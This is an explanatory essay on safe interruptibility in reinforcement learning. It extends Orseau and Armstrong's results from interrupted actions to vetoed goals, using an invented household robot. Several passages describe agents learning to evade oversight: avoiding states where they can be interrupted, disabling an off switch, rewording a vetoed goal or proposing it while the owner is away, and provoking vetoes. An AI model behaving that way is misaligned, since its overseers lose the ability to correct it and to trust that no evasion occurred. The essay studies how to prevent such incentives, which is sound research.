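# Can goal vetoes leave learning unbiased? Safe interruptibility applied to agents that set their own goals

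## Agents that choose their own goals, and what a veto does to them

A learning agent is safely interruptible if an overseer can repeatedly take control of it and it still learns, in the long run, to behave as though nobody would ever step in. Orseau and Armstrong formally defined this property in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) and proved that some standard algorithms have it. In a typical case, a robot is at the edge of a cliff, and someone presses a button that makes it temporarily follow a policy imposed by its overseer, such as stepping back or standing still. This temporary override is called an interruption.

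Some agents choose their own goals, so an overseer can object to those goals as well as to the agent's actions. A person who sees such an agent pick a bad goal may prefer to veto it, which means rejecting that goal and leaving the agent free to act on another. It is an open question whether an agent can be vetoed many times and still learn what it would have learned without the vetoes. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly, so most of the answer has to come from the definitions of the algorithms. The household robot in the example below is invented, as are its numbers.

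### The parts of a learning agent

Reinforcement learning methods train an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and ends up in a new state. The setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP, if the new state and the reward depend only on the current state, the action and chance, not on how the agent got there. The agent's rule for picking an action in each state is its policy.

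The agent is trained to maximise its total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power k, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a case with γ = 0.99. An agent that collects a reward of 1 after 15 steps has a discounted total of 0.86, and one that needs 17 steps has 0.84. If a household robot has two routes to a cup in the kitchen, one of 15 steps and one of 17, training favours the shorter route only because of this difference of 0.02.

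The value of a state is the discounted total reward that the agent can expect from that state onwards under a given policy. Many algorithms instead use Q(s,a), the expected total after taking action a in state s. The agent starts with estimates of these values, corrects them with experience, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. If it always did so, it would never retry an action that looked poor after one unlucky attempt. Agents therefore explore, for instance by acting at random a small fraction of the time. The usual guarantees that the estimates become correct depend on coverage, which means that the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

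Each correction moves an estimate towards an update target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next. Algorithms differ in how they estimate that value. Sarsa, a standard method, uses the action the agent actually takes in the next state, so its target is r + γQ(s′,a′). Q-learning uses the best action available in that state, whatever the agent does next, so its target is r + γ max Q(s′,·), where the maximum is over all actions.

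Suppose the robot reaches the kitchen door, where going straight on has an estimated value of 0.9 and turning back has 0.2, and random exploration makes it turn back. The step to the door earned no reward, so Sarsa's target for that step is 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.20, while Q-learning's is 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89. Sarsa is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the behaviour the agent actually follows, including detours. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it learns the value of one policy from data that another policy produced. The same arithmetic applies if the owner turns the robot round at the door. Her intervention changes Sarsa's target but not Q-learning's, and the 2016 theorems build on that difference.

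### An agent that sets its own goals

So far, an engineer has supplied the reward. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys agents that supply their own, called autotelic from the Greek words for "self" and "end". The paper defines a goal as a compact description of what the agent should bring about, together with a function that scores how well a situation meets that description. The simplest scoring function gives 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise.

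The policy takes the goal as an extra input, so one network can make a robot in the hallway turn left when its goal is a cup and right when its goal is the laundry. The value function also takes the goal as an input, so Q(s,a,g) is the expected discounted reward for goal g after taking action a in state s.

The agent then repeats a loop. It observes its current state, and its goal selector, the component that decides what to attempt next, proposes a goal. The goal-conditioned policy pursues that goal for a time. The agent stores what happened in a replay buffer as transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. Later it draws a batch of transitions from the buffer and computes their rewards for a goal, often a different goal from the one it was pursuing (this is called relabelling). It uses these rewards to update its values and its policy, and then updates the goal selector.

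In the version that Colas and colleagues describe, the buffer stores no rewards. The agent computes them afterwards from its own scoring function. A veto therefore gives the agent no negative reward unless a designer adds a rule to do so. Without such a rule, any influence the veto has on learning must be indirect.

A selector that proposes goals at random wastes effort, because in a large collection some goals are trivial, some are impossible, and a few are occasionally achieved by luck without the agent ever getting better at them. A common remedy is to track competence, the agent's probability of achieving a given goal, and to prefer goals on which competence is changing. Learning progress is the change in competence over a recent period. Many selectors use its absolute value (ALP), so that the agent also returns to goals at which it has got worse, either through forgetting or because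 its surroundings have changed.

Now give the household robot four goals.

| Goal | Competence a month ago | Competence now | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a cup | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Load the dishwasher | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Clear the desk | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Fold a fitted sheet | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The robot has mastered the cup and is making no progress with the sheet. A selector that drew goals strictly in proportion to absolute learning progress would therefore propose the desk three times out of four and the dishwasher the rest of the time. A practical selector would also draw some goals at random, to detect whether the sheet had become learnable. The owner rejects the desk goal, which the robot proposes most often, because she keeps papers there in an order that only she understands.

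### Where a veto enters the loop

Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* that an agent which decided everything for itself, with no regard for anyone's needs, would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They propose letting people teach the agent by influencing how it represents or samples goals. A veto instead changes which goal the agent pursues, and could in principle leave both the representations and the sampling unchanged.

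What kind of agent the robot is depends on whether vetoes change the goals it proposes. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, call an agent autotelic if it generates its goals entirely internally, and teachable if other agents can influence how it generates them. If the robot's proposals shift after a month of vetoes, by this definition its owner has been teaching it, even if she only wanted to protect her papers.

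The owner can step in at two moments. An early veto comes after the selector has proposed a goal but before the robot starts pursuing it. The robot announces the desk, the owner declines, and the robot takes up a fallback goal, say the dishwasher. The executed goal then differs from the proposed one, and the record contains no attempt at the desk. A late veto cuts pursuit short. The robot has already moved two folders when the owner tells it to stop, and it leaves for the dishwasher from wherever it is standing. This leaves a partial attempt on record, which is neither a success nor, in any ordinary sense, a failure.

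The rest of the argument is derived from the loop and includes no measurements. A veto can affect any of the four places where the agent stores what it learns from: its progress estimates, the selector's sampling statistics, the replay buffer and the values.

The progress estimates are the most vulnerable to vetoes, because they drive the robot's choices. After a run of early vetoes, the robot has made no new attempts at the desk, so its estimated competence stays at 0.50. As the weeks pass, the estimate for "a month ago" also becomes 0.50, and the learning progress falls from 0.30 to zero even though the robot has learned nothing new about desks. Late vetoes leave unfinished attempts, and the designer must decide how to record them. Recording them as failures lowers the competence estimate.

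Some selectors prefer goals of intermediate difficulty, rather than goals on which the agent is making progress, and judge difficulty by the share of attempts that succeed. Colas and colleagues point out that a goal can look moderately difficult merely because the environment sometimes makes it impossible. An owner who steps in at random can distort the success rate in the same way. If she cut short half of the robot's trips to fetch a cup, and each of those trips was recorded as a failure, the success rate would drop from 0.95 to about 0.48, and the selector would favour practising a skill the robot had already mastered. Other selectors favour outcomes that are rare in the agent's records, and a cleared desk would stay rare for as long as the owner kept the robot from clearing it.

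Early vetoes leave the replay buffer with fewer transitions near the desk, and more near the dishwasher, than it would otherwise have. Late vetoes add fragments in which the robot walks up to the desk, moves two folders and leaves to handle plates. A learner that treats such a fragment as one continuous attempt to clear the desk could learn the wrong lesson from it.

The owner's switch can affect the value updates directly. Under an on-policy rule, the learned value of approaching the desk reflects the chance that the owner will send the robot elsewhere. An off-policy rule can leave the switch out of its target, as Q-learning does at the kitchen door, but its estimates still depend on the data in the buffer. The four goals usually share one network, so a surplus of dishwasher data may also shift the estimates for the desk.

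These components affect one another in a loop. The progress estimates shape the proposals, the proposals determine what enters the buffer, and the contents of the buffer determine how competent the robot becomes. One wrong entry in a competence record can affect the values within a few passes through the loop, and repairing one component does not guarantee that the others are free of the error.

### What bias means, and the two directions it can take

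Orseau and Armstrong introduce bias with the example of a warehouse robot. It can stay indoors and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. The second reward is larger because the designers want the boxes brought in. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the trip earns nothing. Ignoring the unpaid step of walking out, a trip is now worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The designers didn't change the reward or mean to discourage the trips, but the interventions became part of the task the robot was learning.

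Bias, in this sense, is the difference between what an agent learns with vetoes and what it would have learned without them. Suppose two copies of the household robot work in identical houses, one with an owner who vetoes the desk and one with an owner who never vetoes anything. After a year, the robots will differ in small ways through luck alone. Bias is the part of the difference that would remain after averaging over many such pairs, and it can be in the values, the competence estimates or the selector's proposals. The robot without vetoes serves only as a point of comparison. The definition doesn't assume that it learned anything good, and whether an overseer should want zero bias is a separate question.

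The comparison also counts lost practice as bias. This is the hardest kind to avoid, because a robot that never clears the desk has little to learn desk-clearing from. Discarding all the data affected by a veto does not help either. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories from the training data is likely to introduce its own bias.

Bias can push the robot in two directions. The first is toward avoiding vetoes. Once the desk's learning progress has fallen to zero, a selector that chooses goals by learning progress stops proposing the desk. The owner may be pleased at first, but she objected because of the papers, and once she has filed them she would like the desk cleared. The robot no longer offers, and its records don't show that it stopped because of her veto rather than because it had nothing left to learn. The same pressure could have worse effects in a more capable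 agent. If its goals are sentences and its state includes the owner's location, it can learn to propose "tidy the study" instead, or to propose the desk while she is out, because these proposals draw fewer vetoes. Orseau and Armstrong's motivating example is the counterpart for interruptions, an agent that learns to disable its own off switch.

The robot may also learn to attract vetoes, because ALP uses the absolute value of the change in competence. Suppose that the owner uses late vetoes and the robot records each one as a failure. The competence estimate for the desk falls from 0.50 to 0.20. That change of 0.30 is as large as when the robot was improving, so the selector keeps proposing the desk three times out of four. Each veto therefore helps bring about the next proposal. But the estimate cannot fall below zero, and once it stops changing, the selector stops proposing the desk altogether.

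An overseer has reason to worry about both tendencies. If the robot avoids vetoes, an evening without one is no longer evidence that the owner would have approved of what it did. If it seeks them, she has to keep reviewing a goal that she has already rejected twenty times, and she is more likely to approve it the next time without considering it carefully.

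## What was proved about interrupted actions

Whether interruptions bias a learning agent depends partly on how its designers model them. Designers can treat an interruption as an event in the world, like rain, or as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong modelled it as a change in behaviour, and all their positive results depend on this choice.

### The override as part of the agent

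*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced small test worlds for reinforcement learners, describes what goes wrong when a stop is an event in the world. Suppose a red button switches a robot off, after which it earns no reward. The robot does better by blocking the button if it expects positive future reward, and by pressing the button itself if it expects negative future reward. It has no preference only if it expects exactly zero. A different learning algorithm would not remove these incentives, because the button really changes what the robot can earn, and a good learner will discover that.

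Orseau and Armstrong temporarily override the agent's actions without changing its observations or rewards. The agent then learns as though the robot itself had decided to turn back at the kitchen door. In 2015, Armstrong had instead proposed adjusting the rewards to cancel the bias from a single interruption. Overriding the actions requires no such adjustment, and the framework covers repeated interruptions.

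An interruption scheme has three components, written ⟨I, θ, π^INT⟩. The initiation function I takes the history of actions and observations and returns a number between 0 and 1 for whether an interruption should start. It might return 1 when a sensor detects the edge of a cliff, or when the owner sends a particular signal by remote control. The compliance sequence θ gives a probability θ_t for each time step t, which caps how often interruptions take effect. The interruption policy π^INT picks the actions during an interruption.

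The interruption operator, INT^θ, mixes the interruption policy with the agent's own policy π, which Orseau and Armstrong call the base policy. After history h, the agent takes action a with probability

INT^θ(π)(a|h) = θ_t I(h) π^INT(a|h) + (1 − θ_t I(h)) π(a|h).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the household robot is at the kitchen door. Under its base policy, it goes forward with probability 0.95 and turns back with probability 0.05. Under the interruption policy, it always turns back. The owner presses the button, so I is 1, and θ_t is 0.9. The robot then goes forward with probability 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 and turns back with probability 0.905. If θ_t were 0, the interruption operator would leave the base policy unchanged, and if θ_t were 1, the robot would always turn back.

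Orseau and Armstrong stress that I and θ describe what the agent does once the owner has pressed the button, not how likely she is to press it. The two numbers therefore belong to the agent and not to its environment. The press reaches the agent as an observation, and the designers decide in advance which signals count. As a result, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given reward and next state is the same with or without interruptions. What the robot learns about the consequences of turning back is therefore true whether it chose to turn back or the owner made it do so.

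This depends on the robot storing the action it executed, a requirement the paper does not discuss at length. If the robot chose to go forward, the override turned it round, and the robot stored the action as "forward", it would wrongly learn that going forward through the kitchen door leads to the hallway.

In the 2016 scheme, the agent randomly decides at each step whether to follow the interruption policy, so there is no separate rule for ending an interruption. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a paper on drones that supervisors can take over in flight, keeps the same three components and adds a termination function. This function gives the probability that a supervisor hands control back after a given number of steps, so an override can last for a fixed time or begin at a scheduled time.

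### The definition of safe interruptibility

Armstrong's 2016 post *corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents* describes interruptibility as safe policy change and distinguishes it from corrigibility, defined as safe value change, where the agent wants neither to avoid nor to trigger changes to its values.

The formal definition compares two futures. Let the agent run until time t, overrides included, and call the resulting history h_t. Now imagine that interruptions stop for good. From that point an optimal policy would collect some expected discounted reward, V*(h_t), and the agent's base policy would collect V^π(h_t). The base policy is safely interruptible if, with probability 1,

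V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞.

This must hold for every initiation function and every interruption policy, and for at least one sequence θ that rises to 1. The overseer may therefore interrupt anywhere and impose any behaviour, but the designer controls how quickly the agent becomes fully obedient. A weak form requires only that the gap vanish on average over time.

Both futures start from the same history because some mistakes are permanent. If an override once sent the robot down a staircase it can't climb, the robot may never again earn as much reward as it could have upstairs. The definition compares the robot with an optimal one at the bottom of the stairs, so the fall doesn't count as a failure to learn.

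The 2016 definition compares an agent with optimal behaviour, whereas the household robot's bias was its difference from a twin whose owner never vetoes anything. The two comparisons agree in the limit if both twins eventually behave optimally, but if neither does, the 2016 definition cannot show whether the interruptions made any difference. It also permits any amount of bias along the way, as long as the bias fades.

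By Theorem 7, an agent that already follows the optimal policy trivially satisfies the definition, because the gap is zero from the start. Designers could therefore train a robot without interruptions and add the interruption operator afterwards. The difficult case is a robot that keeps learning while people interrupt it.

### Why an agent that plans for interruptions avoids them

Training an agent to earn as much reward as it can, given that interruptions will happen, produces a base policy that Orseau and Armstrong call int-optimal. They prove in Theorem 8 that this policy is not safely interruptible in general, even in the weak sense, using a counterexample with two states and two actions.

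In state s1, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves the agent in s1. Action a gives a reward of 1 and takes the agent to s2. In s2, action a gives a reward of 1 again, but an interruption there forces the agent to take b, which gives no reward. The discount factor is 0.5, so each reward counts half as much as the one before it.

Without interruptions, the best policy is to always take a, which gives a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. An agent that always takes b in s1 gets 0.9 times as much, or 1.8. It never enters s2, so interruptions cannot reduce its total.

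Suppose now that interruptions in s2 take effect with a probability of at least 0.5. An agent that keeps choosing a earns 1 on its way into s2. In s2 it earns 1 at most half of the time, which is worth at most 0.25 after discounting. Earning the full reward at every later step would add 0.5. The total is therefore at most 1.75, even if we ignore every interruption after the first.

Since 1.8 is more than 1.75, the int-optimal agent stays in s1. It gives up a tenth of its reward at every step to avoid the one state where someone can interrupt it. Its base policy is worth 0.2 less than the optimal one at every time step. Raising θ lowers the value of entering s2 further, to at most 1.5 at θ = 1 by the same calculation. An overseer who checked the records would find no interruptions and no attempts to resist one.

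### Q-learning, Sarsa and the repair

Whether a learning algorithm learns the same values with and without interruptions depends on its update target. Suppose an agent has already learned the correct values for the two-state example. Optimal behaviour is worth 2 from either state, so in s2 action a is worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and action b is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The agent takes a in s1, collects 1 and arrives in s2, where an interruption may force b. It then updates its estimate for taking a in s1. The targets below are not listed in the paper but follow from its rewards and discount, ignoring random exploration.

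| Algorithm | Target without interruption in s2 | Target with interruption in s2 | Average at θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sarsa | 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Safe Sarsa | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Q-learning uses the best action available in s2, and the interruption does not change which action that is. Theorem 14 uses this to prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible. The reward and next state depend only on the current state and the executed action, and the rest of the target is the maximum over the agent's own estimates for the next state. So the average update for a given state and action is the same as it would be without interruptions, and it moves the estimates towards the same fixed point, the table of optimal values. If the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, the estimates converge to that table. As exploration dies away, the base policy picks the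 action with the highest estimate, so it becomes optimal and the gap in the definition goes to zero.

The proof relies on the usual conditions for Q-learning to converge. The number of states must be finite, each state must be reachable from every other, and rewards must be bounded. The learning rates, which set how far each update moves an estimate, must shrink slowly enough for the agent to correct poor initial estimates and quickly enough for random errors to average out.

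Sarsa's target uses the next action that the agent actually takes. When an interruption forces b, the target for entering s2 drops from 2 to 1.5. Orseau and Armstrong show that the estimates then settle at values that satisfy

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[θ I(s′) Q(s′,a^INT) + (1 − θ I(s′)) max Q(s′,·)],

where the average E runs over the next state s′ and over the action a^INT drawn from the interruption policy. The compliance probability appears in the equation, so the agent learns the value of being a robot that people interrupt. In the two-state example it comes to prefer b in s1, as the int-optimal agent does. This is Theorem 15: Sarsa is not safely interruptible, even in the weak sense.

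The interruption distorts Sarsa's estimate for the previous action, the one that led to s2, and this error makes the agent avoid s2. Sarsa can still learn accurately what b does in s2, because the agent did take b. The error can also have the opposite sign. While a Sarsa agent is still exploring clumsily, an overseer may choose better actions than it would, and its estimates for going where she intervenes will then be too high. This follows from the form of the target, and it is one way for an on-policy learner to start seeking interruptions.

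Orseau and Armstrong's repaired algorithm, Safe Sarsa, changes one term in the update. The agent draws a next action from its base policy and uses that action in the target, whether or not it executes it. An agent overridden in s2 therefore computes its target as though it had been free to choose there. The average update no longer contains θ, the estimates converge to the same values as in ordinary Sarsa without interruptions, and Theorem 17 gives Safe Sarsa the same guarantee as Q-learning. The targets exclude only the actions the overseer imposed, so they still include the agent's own exploratory actions until exploration dies away.

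These results are still the basic facts on the subject. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) repeats them in its discussion of where human oversight of learning robots does the most good: Q-learning is already safely interruptible, and Sarsa can be made so.

### Leaving room to explore

Even Q-learning could fail if every interruption took effect, because the agent might never experience the results of the interrupted actions. If an owner turned the robot round each time it reached the kitchen door, it would never see what lies beyond, and its estimate for going forward would stay at its starting value. To prevent this, the designers use a compliance sequence in which θ stays below 1, so that now and then the button does nothing and the robot carries on.

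Orseau and Armstrong require two things of the agent's exploration. The base policy must become greedy in the limit, meaning that the agent ends up choosing whatever it estimates to be best. The policy with interruptions included must still try every action in every state infinitely often. The probability of a random action, ε, has to fall to 0 while θ rises to 1, both slowly enough that the agent never stops exploring.

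The paper gives two schedules that work. One sets ε = c/√n(s) and θ = 1 − c′/√n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to state s so far. The other sets ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t, where t is the time step. In both schedules, c and c′ are constants greater than 0 and no greater than 1.

The proof for the visit-based schedule starts from a state with m available actions in which the overseer always tries to interrupt. The agent takes a given action if the interruption fails, the agent explores, and the random draw picks that action. On the nth visit, this has a probability of at least (1 − θ) × ε × 1/m, which equals cc′/(mn). The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability theory, implies that the agent will take the action infinitely often. If ε and 1 − θ had each shrunk like 1/n, the probabilities would have shrunk like 1/n²,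 their sum would have been finite, and the guarantee would have failed.

θ rises slowly. With both constants set to 1, it reaches 0.9 on the hundredth visit to a state and 0.99 on the ten-thousandth, when the robot still ignores one interruption in a hundred. Under the time-based schedule, θ is only about 0.93 after a million steps. A smaller c′ makes the robot obey more interruptions from the beginning but gives it fewer chances to explore. A stop button that sometimes does nothing would be hard to accept on a robot that could injure someone.

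The schedules are designed for an overseer who tries to interrupt at every step, and θ can rise faster when she interrupts less often. Orseau and Armstrong allow θ to reach 1 early where possible, and they leave open how much faster it can grow in general. But if θ is 1 from the start, the proof does not cover any state in which I is always 1, because the agent never chooses its own action there.

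A similar shortage of experience affects methods that adjust the policy directly. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) analyzes the case where a fixed intervention policy replaces the learned one in certain states. The learned policy receives no training signal from those steps, and it can remain unreliable in the states that trigger interventions most often. A common remedy is to train the agent to imitate the intervening policy. This solves the shortage but gives up indifference, since the agent learns to do what the overseer made it do.

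Predictable interruptions are a separate problem. If someone stops the robot for an hour every night at 2 a.m., it should put down the plates at 1:55, so it has to expect the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that this may require a completely different solution.

They also prove, in Theorem 18, that an idealised, uncomputable agent, which learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment, can have the weak form of the property if θ rises as 1 − 1/log(t + 1). They leave open whether methods that search directly among policies can be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt (2021) later showed, in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, that black-box versions of such methods adapt to overrides.

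### Neutral updates

The 2016 definition is of little use when nobody knows what the optimal policy is or whether the agent will reach it. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues faced this problem in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which studies several agents learning at the same time, where the best action for each depends on what the others do.

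In the paper's example, two self-driving cars are on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and Adam stops braking. Bob's car has learned to prevent Adam's interruptions even though Bob has never interrupted it himself.

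El Mhamdi and colleagues replace convergence to the optimum with two conditions on the process of learning, and they call the result dynamic safe interruptibility. One is coverage: for some sequence θ that rises to 1, the agents keep returning to every state and trying every action there. The other concerns single updates. Given the current Q-values, the state and the executed action, the probability distribution of the next Q-values must not depend on θ:

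P(Q_{t+1} | Q_t, s_t, a_t, θ) = P(Q_{t+1} | Q_t, s_t, a_t).

Neutral learning rules make this possible. A rule is neutral if its update formula does not contain θ and no stored experience depends on θ once the state, the executed action and the Q-values are fixed. Q-learning is neutral because it stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state, and the environment alone determines the last two. Sarsa also stores the next action, which depends on whether an interruption took effect, so it is not neutral. Safe Sarsa is neutral because it draws that action from the base policy. A single agent with a neutral rule and enough exploration satisfies both conditions.

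This definition does not require the agent to become optimal, which El Mhamdi and colleagues consider an advantage for agents that store their values in a neural network, where proofs of convergence are often lacking. The guarantee is also weaker. Each update is what it would have been without interruptions, but interruptions push the agent towards certain states, so it may perform some updates far more often than it otherwise would. If learning could converge to more than one result, this imbalance can determine which one it reaches. A network may also fit the frequently visited states too closely at the expense of others.

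A neutral rule is not enough if the stored experience leaves out something that an interruption changed. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with two Q-learners that each see only their own action. Both receive a reward of 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. The first agent plays 0. The second currently prefers 1, and interruptions also force it to play 1, so it plays 0 only when it is not interrupted and happens to pick 0 while exploring. The first agent therefore receives a reward with probability (1 − θ)ε/2. If ε is 0.2, that is 10 per cent without interruptions and 1 per cent at θ = 0.9, for the same action in the same state. The first agent has no record of the second agent's action, so it attributes the difference to its own. Safe interruptibility can be proved again if the agents observe each other's actions, or if a signal marks interrupted steps and the agents discard them.

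### Why the condition extends to a goal selector

El Mhamdi and colleagues formally state the neutrality condition only for Q-values, which they note is too narrow for some methods. An agent may choose its actions by predicting what its opponents will do, and interruptions can alter those predictions without changing the Q-values. They write that in such cases the condition should cover "any quantity the policy depends on (and not just the Q-values)". Their four theorems do not cover this recommended extension.

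They had other agents in mind, but the same reasoning applies to an agent that sets its own goals. An ordinary Q-learner chooses actions using its Q-values and its exploration rate. In the visit-based schedule that rate depends on a counter, and the counter is harmless in this sense, since it goes up by one at each visit whether or not an interruption follows. The household robot's actions also depend on its current goal, which the selector chooses using competence estimates, learning progress or other statistics. Let z be any one of these statistics and g_t the executed goal. The extended condition, which is an inference from the remark and not a formula in the paper, is then

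P(z_{t+1} | z_t, Q_t, s_t, a_t, g_t, θ) = P(z_{t+1} | z_t, Q_t, s_t, a_t, g_t).

The cup-fetching robot can violate it. If the robot records late vetoes as failures, its success rate falls as more of them take effect, so the next competence estimate depends on θ. This could happen even if the robot used Q-learning and met every condition of Theorem 14. It would learn the correct value of every action on the way to a cup, but its selector would still send it to practise fetching cups needlessly.

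An early veto can satisfy the neutrality condition and still harm learning. If the owner replaces the desk with the dishwasher before the robot sets off, the robot can update its dishwasher statistics just as if it had chosen the dishwasher. But a strict veto on the desk breaks coverage, because the robot never pursues that goal from any state, and no update rule can make up for the missing attempts.

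## From overridden actions to rejected goals: what carries over and what does not

Choosing a goal is also an action, on a longer timescale, and researchers in hierarchical reinforcement learning treat it as one. Colas and colleagues describe a high-level policy that picks goals and a lower-level policy that pursues them. A veto then overrides the high-level policy's action. Nobody seems to have published an analysis of which parts of the 2016 proofs still hold in that case. The veto operator and the conclusions drawn from it below are derived from the published definitions, and the household robot's numbers are again invented.

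### The veto operator

Let x be the information the selector has when it chooses, and let σ(g|x) be the probability that it proposes goal g. The veto function v(x,g) returns a number between 0 and 1 for whether the overseer rejects that proposal, and θ is the compliance probability. When a veto takes effect, the agent draws a goal from a fallback distribution f(g|x). It therefore ends up pursuing goal g with probability

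VETO^θ(σ)(g|x) = σ(g|x)(1 − θ v(x,g)) + V(x) f(g|x),

where V(x) is the total vetoed probability, the sum of σ(g′|x) θ v(x,g′) over all goals g′.

The first term is the chance that the agent proposes g and keeps it. The second is the chance that it loses some proposal and gets g instead. In the interruption operator, σ corresponds to the base policy π, f to the interruption policy π^INT, and v to the initiation function I. If v had the same value for every goal, V(x) would equal θv(x) and the formula would reduce to the 2016 operator. An interruption is thus the special case of a veto in which the overseer's decision does not depend on what the agent was about to do.

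Suppose the robot picks a goal uniformly at random a tenth of the time and otherwise follows absolute learning progress. The owner vetoes only the desk, θ is 0.9, and the fallback is always the dishwasher. The last column shows what would happen if she overrode every proposal instead.

| Goal | Proposed | Executed, desk vetoed | Executed, all proposals overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the desk | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
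| Load the dishwasher | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.925 |
| Fetch a cup | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
| Fold a fitted sheet | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.0025 |

The veto removes practice only on the desk, while the blanket override also removes nine tenths of the practice on the cup and the sheet, although the owner objects to neither.

### A veto depends on the proposal

In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, the initiation function takes only the history up to the current step, which does not include the action the agent is about to take. A designer can use it to stop the robot whenever the robot is in the study, but not to stop it only when it is about to clear the desk. A veto function has to respond to what the agent is about to do, so Theorem 14, the result for Q-learning, does not cover the veto operator as it stands.

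The more general theorem of Langlois and Everitt does apply, because it lets the executed action depend on the state and the agent's whole policy. It also covers a robot with no fixed fallback, which keeps proposing goals until the owner accepts one. The probability that this robot executes a given goal depends on all its proposal probabilities. With a strict veto on the desk, for example, it would load the dishwasher with probability 0.25/0.30, or about 0.83.

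One can also keep the 2016 framework by splitting the choice in two. The robot first announces a goal, and the announcement enters the history. It then chooses which goal to start, and the owner can override that second choice. The initiation function can then depend on the announced goal. However, the robot has more to explore, because it has to try starting every goal after every announcement, which makes sixteen combinations instead of four.

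Whichever framework one uses, a veto that depends on the proposal gives a badly designed agent another way to avoid oversight. Langlois and Everitt distinguish an adversarial state incentive, where the agent seeks states where people modify its actions less, from an adversarial policy incentive, where it changes its policy to avoid triggering a modification. The 2016 initiation function allows only the first, as when the agent stays out of the study. Rewording the desk goal as "tidy the study" is an example of the second.

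### A rejected goal produces no data

An interrupted robot still gathers accurate data about the one task it is learning. But when an early veto moves an agent from the desk to loading the dishwasher, its data are about the dishwasher, and it can't use them to learn values for the desk unless it relabels them.

Vetoing a goal leaves more unlearned than overriding an action. If the robot's world has 1,000 states and 5 actions, it has 5,000 values to learn for each goal. When its owner always turns it round at the door, the robot can't learn the value of going forward there, or the values of any states it can reach only through that door. It can't learn any of the 5,000 values for reaching the desk if the owner always vetoes that goal before it sets off.

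Late vetoes do leave data, but it is hard to value an attempt that someone else ended. Orseau and Armstrong remark that their framework resembles that of options, which are actions extended over time, each with its own policy and a rule for when to stop. Pursuing a goal fits this description. *Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy* (Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues, 2017) showed that in ordinary option learning the stopping rule affects both the values the agent finally learns and how quickly it learns them. An owner who often stops the desk goal early would therefore lower the value the selector gives it.

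Their algorithm, Q(β), separates the rule by which options actually end from the rule that the values should reflect. If the agent is in state s while pursuing option o, the future part of its update target is

(1 − β(s)) q(s,o) + β(s) E q(s,·),

where q(s,o) is the value of carrying on, E q(s,·) is the average value of choosing again, and β(s) is the probability of stopping under the rule the designer wants the values to reflect.

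Say the robot has moved two folders. Carrying on is worth 0.8 and choosing again is worth 0.3. The robot would never give up here on its own, so β is 0 and the expression equals 0.8. If the owner stops it half the time and the algorithm uses that rate instead, the result is 0.55. With Q(β), the result stays at 0.8 whether or not she intervenes, much as Safe Sarsa's target ignores an imposed action.

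Harutyunyan and colleagues designed Q(β) for efficiency rather than oversight. Long options speed up learning, whereas options that stop often allow a better final policy, and Q(β) lets a designer get some of each benefit. When applied to vetoes, it corrects the learning target but can't supply missing data. If the owner always steps in at the second folder, the robot never finds out what comes after it, and nothing corrects the estimate of 0.8.

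### When the reward is the agent's own progress

Theorem 14 assumes that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and the executed action. For example, a robot earns the same reward for carrying a box indoors however many boxes it has carried before. But a reward for learning progress also depends on past practice, because practice leaves the agent less to learn.

Suppose each week of practice closes a tenth of the gap between the robot's competence at the desk and perfect competence. The robot's competence starts at 0.50 and reaches 0.83 after ten weeks, when one more week would add about 0.017. Its twin, whose owner vetoed the desk in eight of those ten weeks, reaches only 0.60, and one more week would add about 0.04. If both selectors then choose the desk in the same house, the twin's selector earns more than twice the reward of the other. The vetoes caused this difference,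 so the reward for a given goal in a given house depends on θ, and the selector's update is not neutral.

Adding competence to x removes the problem in this example, because a week's gain is then 0.1 × (1 − competence), however the robot reached that level. In the standard loop that Colas and colleagues describe, the selector's inputs are the initial state and the set of goals, and whatever it has learned about competence is stored in its own adjustable statistics. To apply the theorem, a designer would have to make competence an explicit part of the state.

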